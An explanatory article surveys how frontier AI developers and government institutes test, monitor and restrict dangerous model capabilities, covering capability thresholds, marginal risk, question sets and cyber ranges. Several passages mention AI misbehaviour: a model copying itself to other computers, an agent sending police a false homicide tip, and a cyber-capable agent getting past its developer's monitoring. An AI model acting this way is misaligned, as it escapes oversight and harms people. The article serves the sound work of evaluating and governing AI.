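# Measuring, monitoring and mitigating potentially harmful capabilities of frontier AI models

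## What measuring, monitoring and mitigating mean

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their models for abilities that could cause serious harm, watch how people use the models after release, and try to keep those abilities from doing damage. On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in England. They encouraged "all relevant actors" to be open and accountable about how they plan to "measure, monitor and mitigate potentially harmful capabilities", along with any effects those capabilities may have. Their stated aim was to prevent misuse and "issues of control", and to keep AI from amplifying other risks.

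This is a modest request. The governments asked for openness about plans, and the qualifier "context-appropriate" left each actor to judge how much openness its situation called for. "All relevant actors" could mean almost anyone, though the preceding sentence places a "particularly strong responsibility" on those who develop the most powerful systems. The declaration does not ask anyone to hold back a particular model, and it contains no test method, no level of ability at which a developer has to act, and no penalty for a developer that does nothing. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, the Cambridge researcher Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) welcomed the call for transparency on the day it appeared but thought the testing itself was far from mature. He pointed out that nobody can easily guarantee the safety of a system that can act in many different ways in open-ended settings.

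### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the Bletchley summit, calls a model general-purpose if it can do many kinds of task in different contexts. Because frontier models are defined by comparison with other models of their time, the models that qualify keep changing. In early December 2026 the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #197*, described OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model; the systems that the governments had in mind in 2023 stopped qualifying long ago.

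A harmful capability is something a model can do that could cause serious harm if someone misuses it or if the model acts outside its instructions. Many of these capabilities are also useful. A model that finds software flaws helps engineers fix them but also helps intruders exploit them, so developers rarely try to delete the ability outright.

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Loss of control means that a model acts in ways that neither its users nor its developer want, and that people cannot readily correct or stop it. Loss of control has become a more concrete danger with agents, which are models connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carry out multi-step tasks. An agent can act on a mistake that a chatbot would only display to its user. The Associated Press, in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), mentioned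 an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

A safeguard is any measure, in the model or around it, that stops people or the model itself from using a capability to cause harm. Safeguards around a model work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its numerical parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and alter it.

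The signatories were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they described disinformation as an existing risk that frontier AI might amplify. The distinction affects what one can measure. A laboratory can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network or helps a beginner with a biological procedure. It is much harder to find out before release whether large numbers of machine-written falsehoods change what a population believes, and the evidence may come only from observing the effects after release.

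### The first government list of practices

On 27 October 2023, five days before the governments agreed the declaration, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which includes some of what the declaration lacks. The government described it as the world's first overview of safety processes for frontier AI. It groups 42 practices under nine processes. Some developers already followed some of these practices, and academics and civil society groups had proposed others. Six of the nine processes matched commitments that many leading companies had made in July 2023. The government presented the practices as options, required no particular combination, and acknowledged that some might prove infeasible or undesirable.

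This table groups the UK government's processes under the declaration's terms "measure", "monitor" and "mitigate". The grouping is a matter of interpretation, because the government did not organise its processes this way and several of them fit under more than one term.

| Process | Practices | Main verb | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Measure | Test during and after training, and again after release |
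| Data input controls and audits | 4 | Measure, mitigate | Search training data for information about weapons and remove it |
| Prioritising research on risks | 4 | Measure, mitigate | Improve test methods; build defensive tools before release |
| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Monitor | Tell governments about incidents and near-misses |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Monitor | Give outsiders a public channel for reporting flaws |
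| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Monitor, mitigate | Filter requests and answers; restrict suspicious accounts |
| Security controls, including for model weights | 8 | Mitigate | Protect the weights from theft |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Mitigate | Mark machine-made images so that others can recognise them |
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | All three | Decide in advance which test results call for which safeguards |

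Measuring relies mostly on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, and on red teaming, in which people examine a system as an adversary would. The UK government wanted developers to start before the model exists, by testing smaller or similar models to see how dangerous abilities grow with size. It also wanted them to test for both capability and controllability. Capability tests check whether the model can, for example, write code that exploits a software flaw, deceive people, or help someone obtain a biological, chemical or radiological weapon. Controllability means the model's propensity to use its abilities in ways that nobody intended. The two overlap. The government's own example of a controllability problem, a model that copies itself to other computers and runs there, requires an ability as well as a tendency, so a developer who tested for only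 one would learn rather little about the danger.

Monitoring covers both the developer's own observation of use and the reports it receives from outside. The officials recommended a mixture of automated and human review, because software misses complex cases and people cannot read everything. They also raised a privacy concern about keeping logs for several months. Those logs may be the only way to reconstruct a serious case of misuse, but they also contain the private conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

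Mitigation is the broadest of the three, ranging from removing hazardous material before training to withdrawing a released model. The weights of a dangerous model may need protection while it is still in training, because someone who steals them can use the model without a public release.

### How the three tasks depend on one another

Safeguards have drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate requests, identity checks keep some people out, and close observation intrudes on privacy. Mitigation depends on measurement because a developer that knows nothing about its model's abilities can only guess where these drawbacks are justified. But tests before release cover only the uses that the testers thought of and the version of the model they had. The developer needs monitoring to learn whether the safeguards hold against real users, and can use the findings to design the next round of tests.

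The UK government described most of these links in 2023. It said developers should use evaluation results to decide which other practices to adopt, and should assess the remaining risk once safeguards were in place. They might need to do a new risk assessment after a substantial change to a model, such as giving it access to a new tool. Depending on the results of tests after release, a developer could update its safeguards, tighten security, temporarily limit access or roll back the release.

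An invented model, Heron, can illustrate the sequence. Before the main training run, the developer tests a smaller relative of Heron and sees that skill at finding software flaws rises with size, so it schedules cyber tests. Halfway through training, Heron breaks into a simulated company network that the smaller model had failed to breach. The developer had already decided that a model at this level would need stronger protection, so it tightens security around the weights, trains Heron to refuse requests for attacks, and adds a classifier, a smaller model that labels text or activity as harmful or harmless. It reserves the full cyber ability for security firms whose identity it has checked. Testers then probe the protected version, and the developer fixes what they find before it releases Heron to a few hundred customers and later to the public. In the third month, reviewers investigate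 and ban a group of accounts whose requests the classifier keeps blocking. In the logs they also notice that a legitimate customer has connected Heron to a new software tool, and that with this tool Heron completes tasks it had failed in every test before release. Because the old test results no longer describe the product, the developer suspends the connection and tests Heron with the tool attached. It finds that its safeguards don't cover a stage of an attack that nobody had thought Heron could manage. It extends them, repeats the test, and keeps that test for Heron's successor.

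If the developer had published Heron's weights, most of the second half of that story could not have happened. The developer could not have read logs from copies on other people's machines or suspended access to them, and users could have removed the safeguards. The decision to release an open-weight model therefore has to rest almost entirely on measurements made before release. The UK government acknowledged that open release has large benefits for researchers, including safety researchers, and advised developers to try small or reversible releases before irreversible ones.

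Learning from use is also too slow for a harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens. It is reasonable for a run of fraudulent emails, since the developer can tighten a filter after the first hundred. The officials therefore advise setting thresholds deliberately low, so that safeguards are ready before a model reaches the level that seriously worries its developer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies on the same day as the government's list, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In a rapid review, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared all of these policies except Inflection's with the 42 practices. They gave two points for a practice that a policy clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a practice it failed to meet. Anthropic received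 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy on responsible capability scaling, the process that connects test results to safeguards. None of the six met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, which includes being able to withdraw a model quickly. The scores reflect what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and the reviewers treated the list as "best practice" although the government had offered it as a set of options.

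Policies connecting these activities have since become common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early ones and found that all of them provided for testing during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting if safeguards proved insufficient. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. Most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law, as several participants at Bletchley had expected.

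### Who does the work

Developers do most of it, because they hold the weights, the training data and the records of use.

Government institutes let the state test developers' claims itself. The UK launched the first, the AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley summit, and it is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*, listed AISI's core functions as testing advanced systems, doing safety research and helping national and international bodies exchange information. Its US counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the centre had completed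 more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

Outside evaluators are firms and non-profit organisations, such as METR, that examine models or safety practices and are not part of the developer or the state. The Associated Press noted that large developers can limit these evaluators' access or do without them, which makes their position weaker than the word "independent" suggests. That may be changing in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The hiring follows from a voluntary accord that developers signed in September.

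## Deciding what to measure: threat models and capability thresholds

"AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify who the terrorists are, what they are trying to do, where they would otherwise fail, or how much help from a model would matter. To test for such a risk, a developer first writes a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and where a model would make a difference. The developer then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which it will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls this kind of rule an if-then commitment.

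### From a worry to a test

In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers build threat models. They choose a broad area such as biological weapons, then work with specialists on threat scenarios of how a threat could lead to severe harm. The specialists look for the bottleneck, the step that stops most would-be attackers today. If the specialists think novices fail because they lack practical laboratory skills, the developer tests whether novices can complete laboratory procedures with a model's help.

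A model may know a lot of biology and still not help novices past that bottleneck. The developer can then argue that the risk would stay low even if everyone had the model. This argument depends on the specialists having picked the right bottleneck. If most novices give up earlier because they lack money or patience, the laboratory test measures something less important than its designers think.

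The choice of actor matters just as much. A state weapons programme already employs people with laboratory skills, so a model that teaches those skills adds little there, but it could greatly improve a novice's chances of building a weapon. When the worry is loss of control, the actor is the model itself. Anthropic's threshold for this danger covers systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Whether a system meets it depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and what they let it access, so a company could cross the threshold by giving an existing model more responsibility.

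Developers don't write thresholds for every danger. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a kind of capability has to meet five criteria before the company sets thresholds for it:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to the harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
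- The harm is "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost.
- People would feel the harm immediately, or could not feasibly remedy it.

OpenAI has put biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement in this group. It keeps nuclear and radiological weapons on a separate list for further research.

### Marginal risk

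The "net new" criterion is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. A model that repeats a fact from a library book adds very little. To estimate marginal risk, a developer has to decide which tools count as existing, and the large developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) measures help with novel weapons relative to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI.

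Those baselines are fixed, but when developers decide whether to release a model, they may also compare it with their rivals' current models. Google DeepMind reasons that if a rival's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision in which the argument plays a major role.

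A model can be far above a threshold when its developer compares it with the tools of 2021, yet add almost no risk compared with a competitor's model released last month. Both results can be correct, so anyone reading that a model's marginal risk is low needs to know which comparison the developer made.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a small group has to complete four steps to cause some harm. Without a model, its chances of completing them are 80%, 50%, 50% and 5%. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all four is the product:

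0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

The table shows what happens when a model helps in different places.

| Help from the model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| 20 points on the easiest step | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5% | 1.25% |
| 20 points on the hardest step | 80% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Some help on every step | 90% | 70% | 70% | 10% | 4.4% |

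The same gain of 20 percentage points multiplies the group's overall chance of success by 1.25 on the easiest step and by five on the hardest. The group already succeeds at step 1 four times out of five, so even perfect help with that step would multiply the overall chance by only 1.25. Perfect help with step 4 would multiply it by 20. In general, help with a step that has a success rate of *p* can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/*p*, which is why developers look so hard for bottlenecks.

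In the last row, a developer that tested only step 4 would see that step's success rate double and might expect the total to rise to 2%, but it actually rises to 4.4%. The Frontier Model Forum describes a more expensive kind of assessment that simulates long stretches of a scenario, partly so that the result doesn't depend on finding the right bottleneck.

Independence means that a group that completes one step is neither more nor less likely than other groups to complete the next. This is often false. For example, 5% of groups might be highly skilled and complete every step, while no other group completes step 4. Each step could have the same success rate as before, but the overall chance of success without a model would be 5%, five times the calculated figure. Help with step 1 would add nothing. Perfect help with step 4 could raise the total to as much as 50%, if the groups that can do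 step 2 can also do steps 1 and 3. In this case the calculation gets the level of risk badly wrong but still identifies the right bottleneck.

Other kinds of dependence between steps can also lead an analyst to misidentify the bottleneck. If the half of groups that can do step 2 are the half that cannot do step 3, no group succeeds, however much help it gets with step 4. An analyst can avoid assuming independence by estimating the chance of each step among groups that have completed the earlier ones. The product is then exact, but there may be very little evidence about late steps that few real groups have reached.

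A full estimate of the risk would also include the number of groups that try and the damage done when one succeeds, both of which a model could increase.

### The companies' thresholds compared

This table paraphrases some of three developers' current thresholds. Anthropic uses the labels CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards that developers publish with their models. Its policy defines the same two thresholds without the labels.

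| Developer and threshold | What the model has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | Remove existing bottlenecks to larger-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Either find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a high-level goal alone |
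| Anthropic: CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: CB-2 | Replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| Google DeepMind: critical capability level, cyber | Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
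| Google DeepMind: critical capability level, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Give actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

A threshold is stricter if a less capable model can reach it, because the developer has to act sooner. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Critical level is based on what a model can do on its own, while Google DeepMind's level is based on how much more harm people could do with its help. A model that made skilled attackers ten times as productive, but needed their guidance throughout, could reach Google DeepMind's level without reaching OpenAI's Critical level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an internet forum, raised a similar concern that models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything, in this case about OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's current policy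 has no threshold for cyberattacks, although METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the company's 2025 policy covered.

The forum critique also called the Critical level "extremely high". In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached that level, less than 17 months after the company published the definition. By late October a much cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, had reached it too, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). OpenAI was then still using the April 2025 version of its framework, which has no cyber level above Critical and so can no longer distinguish Astra from a far more dangerous model. OpenAI had promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework.

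The weapons thresholds are easier to compare because all three companies have one for attackers with modest skills or resources. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic's CB-1 also requires that the attackers could use the weapon and that the damage could be catastrophic, while Google DeepMind's threshold requires additional expected harm at severe scale. As written, OpenAI's threshold is the strictest because a model can reach it without meeting these conditions on harm or use. In April 2026, Google DeepMind narrowed the gap by introducing a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm.

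CB-2 is unusually specific about its actor and bottleneck. Anthropic imagines a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but, without the model's help, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapons could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19. This wording dates from May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, notes that the previous version covered help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and that Anthropic considered the new text a clarification.

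Anthropic and OpenAI give numbers for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI plausibly contributing to the doubling. If progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 in the same period. OpenAI's Critical level can require the next generation of model to arrive in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no figure. On speed alone, a model could cross Anthropic's threshold and remain well short of OpenAI's.

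### What companies promised at Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds for severe risks and publish safety frameworks. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and METR listed Samsung separately because its framework dealt with on-device AI.

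METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 published frameworks, the exceptions being those from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. By that count, fewer than half of the signatories had published thresholds from which an outsider could learn when they intended to act.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, explain how they define and assess any thresholds, and follow the framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that their model has not reached. A developer that does this would have to add a higher tier when a model reached the top one.

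### Are the thresholds too vague to fail?

Critics say a developer can always interpret its thresholds so that its model passes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of 12 companies' frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 54% on the study's scale, three times the median.

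The developers concede part of this. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for AI research, but wrote on its policy page that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Still, developers do sometimes decide that their models have crossed a capability threshold. Astra is one example. Another is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought had probably crossed CB-1, according to the third-party summary *CB Threat Models*. OpenAI tightened its security before it was certain about Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level and was already pausing some internal work.

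The Astra case also shows how much the wording leaves to OpenAI's judgment. The company's threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems. The expert-led tests it described publicly covered a browser and an operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI took the cautious view that the model met the threshold. If it had decided that this was not yet "many", outsiders could not have used the definition to prove it wrong.

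The developers' main defence is that precise rules go out of date. Anthropic began with tests chosen in advance and a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and a threshold. It dropped both in 2024, arguing that fixed tests might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early, and that the science could not yet support an exact margin. These arguments have some merit, but breaches of a precise rule are much easier to detect than breaches of a rule that requires a convincing argument. In its first year under the policy, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin.

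As a remedy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. That would address most of the objection even if the thresholds stayed imprecise, since courts and regulators routinely apply imprecise standards. Currently, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the final judgement on the company's own risk assessments.

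### Harms that build up slowly

The other common objection is that testing for one catastrophe at a time misses damage that accumulates. OpenAI's criteria exclude much of this damage by design, because a harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy to qualify for a threshold. If a model made millions of frauds slightly more convincing, the losses could eventually reach hundreds of billions of dollars, even though no single fraud would match a threat scenario.

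Risk can also accumulate across models. Suppose ten releases from various companies each raise some risk by 10% over the one before. Each company can truthfully say that its own release changed little, yet the risk has grown by a factor of about 2.6. Evaluators would see this growth if they compared each release with a fixed baseline, such as 2021, but not if they compared it with current rivals.

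The developers reply that thresholds are only one of their tools. OpenAI says it sets its thresholds high so that the worst dangers get enough attention, and that its other safeguards cover lesser harms. Anthropic makes the same point about its usage rules and its research on social effects. It also promises to estimate overall risk, and to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk even if it adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

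Google DeepMind has come closest to setting a threshold for gradual harm. Its level for harmful manipulation covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over repeated interactions. The company calls this level exploratory, and argues that very costly security measures are harder to justify because the harms are slower and society may be able to defend against them.

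The division of labour is reasonable up to a point. It is hard to write a threat model for a slow social harm, because there may be no bottleneck for a model to remove. But the main advantage of thresholds is that the developer has said in advance what would make it act, and that is missing for the dangers they leave out.

Dangers can also combine across domains. OpenAI recognises in its framework that a model that was good at cyberattacks and could act alone for long periods might get past the company's own monitoring, which would weaken its defences against every other risk. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman more recently proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities in general. They would base these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well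 a model predicts the next piece of a text. A general limit could catch a model whose danger comes from several abilities together, though it would do little about harm that accumulates while abilities stay the same. It would also be hard to enforce at present. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

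## Testing models on tasks: question sets, agent tasks and simulated networks

A capability threshold is only useful if the developer can tell when a model reaches it. Sets of written questions take the fewest resources to run, and testers can put them to dozens of models. Agent tasks take more because the model gets tools, a goal and time to work. Cyber ranges take the most. They are simulated computer networks on which testers can try out attacks without touching real systems. AISI spent five months building its newest range, and a typical run on it lasts most of a day or longer.

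### Question sets

AISI describes the usual method as prompting a model with hundreds of questions and scoring the answers automatically. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI released in October 2026. Scale developed it with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, and the government chose the subject. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts compiled the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them.

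DualChem consists of realistic questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas existing tests mostly used openly harmful requests. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, gave the example of synthesising a protein, where the same process could lead to a useful material or a dangerous one.

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. The typical model answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best about 67%. If we treat the 600 questions as a random sample of the ones Scale could have asked, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The gap between typical and top models is therefore much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain a two-point gap between two models.

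It's hard to know how worrying a score of 50% is without a human score for comparison. It would be alarming if professional chemists averaged 20%, but much less so if they averaged 90%. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) includes such a comparison. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, each of which requires the test-taker to pick out every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. A list of five statements allows 32 selections, so guessing rarely works. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a leading model of early 2025, scored 44%.

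A high score like this shows that a model can supply knowledge that specialists often lack. Sehwag said Scale also wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get. A question set tests only the model, so measuring how much the model's help improves what novices achieve requires trials with human participants.

Low scores can be more informative than high scores. A model that gets basic questions wrong is unlikely to guide anyone through a difficult procedure, so a developer may be able to skip the expensive tests. This conclusion is sound only if the testers have prompted the model well and know how many questions it refused to answer. If they count refusals as wrong answers, the score will understate the capability of a model that refuses often.

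Testers also have to keep the questions secret. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that Scale had held its data back for this reason. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions or the answer key for errors.

### Agent tasks

The standard agent task in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge. The tester hides a string of characters, called the flag, on a server, and the agent has to exploit the server's weaknesses to retrieve it. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that scoring is easy because a program only has to check whether the string matches. But an agent that does nine tenths of the work scores zero, the same as an agent that does nothing.

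AISI sorts its challenges into levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert". No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

These challenges test single skills, and the agent can assume there is a flaw to find. FrontierCyber, from the security company Irregular, is a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Irregular plants no flaws, so an agent can't be sure there is one to find and may have to discover one that nobody knew about. Irregular worked with OpenAI on *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which Astra solved 86 of the challenges and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. This table shows the success rates by difficulty.

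| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Irregular's predictions evidently don't match what models find difficult, at least below the Elite level. A developer that used solving hard tasks as its warning sign could therefore be surprised by what its model can already do.

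Results also depend on how a test defines success. In one case Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code inside the browser's process. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally contains such an intrusion, so an attacker would have needed another flaw to take over an ordinary user's browser.

Testers also have to decide how to count repeated attempts. On another of Irregular's test suites, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. The average matters to an attacker who will be caught after the first failure, but one who can retry unnoticed only needs to succeed once. The "at least once" figure also rises with the number of attempts. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 67% chance of solving it at least once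 in five independent attempts.

### Time horizons

A success rate of 60% on short tasks may be less impressive than 20% on long ones. METR puts results on a common scale by measuring the length of each task as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It runs a model on tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time a human takes to complete a task, and *p* is the model's predicted chance of success. METR estimates *h* and β from the results. *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

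The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work. A model with a five-hour horizon might spend only ten minutes on a task that takes a person five hours, whether it succeeds or fails.

For many purposes 50% is too unreliable, so METR also reports an 80% horizon. The gap between the two depends only on β. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

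p/(1 − p) = exp(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

At 80% the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Taking logarithms of both sides, and writing *t*₈₀ for the 80% horizon, gives:

β(log₂ h − log₂ t₈₀) = ln 4, so h/t₈₀ = 2^(ln 4/β)

METR's December 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 serve as an example, although the model is no longer at the frontier and METR has since replaced the set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 289 minutes and the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio is 10.7, or about 3.42 doublings, so β is 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by exp(−0.41), or about two thirds. The formula predicts a 43% success rate for an eight-hour task.

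If another model had the same 289-minute horizon but a β of 1, its 80% horizon would be 111 minutes. The two models would look equal in a chart of 50% horizons, but the second would be much more dependable on tasks of an hour or two. The curve can also give absurd results far from the middle, such as a 99% horizon of about seven seconds for Opus 4.5. That figure is not realistic, but it shows how little a 50% horizon reveals about the length of task a model can do nearly every time.

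METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model's time horizon might be very different in another field. AISI has applied the same idea to a narrow set of cyber tasks. It found that the length of task models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded the earlier trend.

By the spring of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate *h* in the formula, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than *h*, including long ones that the model often fails. If a model solves almost every task, a wide range of values for *h* fits the results about equally well.

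### The Last Ones

Real cyberattacks require many skills in sequence, and one failure can end the attempt. AISI built its cyber ranges to measure how well agents can carry out such sequences. On the early ranges, experts arranged machines, services and vulnerabilities into a chain of attacks, and the agent started with access to the network.

The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps in nine milestones and ends with the theft of data from a protected internal database. The agent has to explore the network, obtain login details and move from one machine to another. AISI now estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. The original paper on the network, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,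 estimated 14 hours, so these human times are rather rough.

Counting the steps a model completes in an attack measures partial progress, which all-or-nothing capture-the-flag challenges do not. AISI could therefore see models getting closer to finishing the attack in that study, even though none did. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed an average of 9.8 steps on the same budget.

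Some steps take longer than others, however. The best run in the study reached step 22, or 69% of the steps, but those steps account for only about six of the estimated 14 hours of human work (43%). An average step count can therefore make a model look closer to finishing the task than it is.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten runs with a budget of 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven unsuccessful runs averaged just under 18. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 with the larger budget. Mythos Preview's scores were still rising at the token limit, so it would probably have done better with more compute.

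Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. A later version finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

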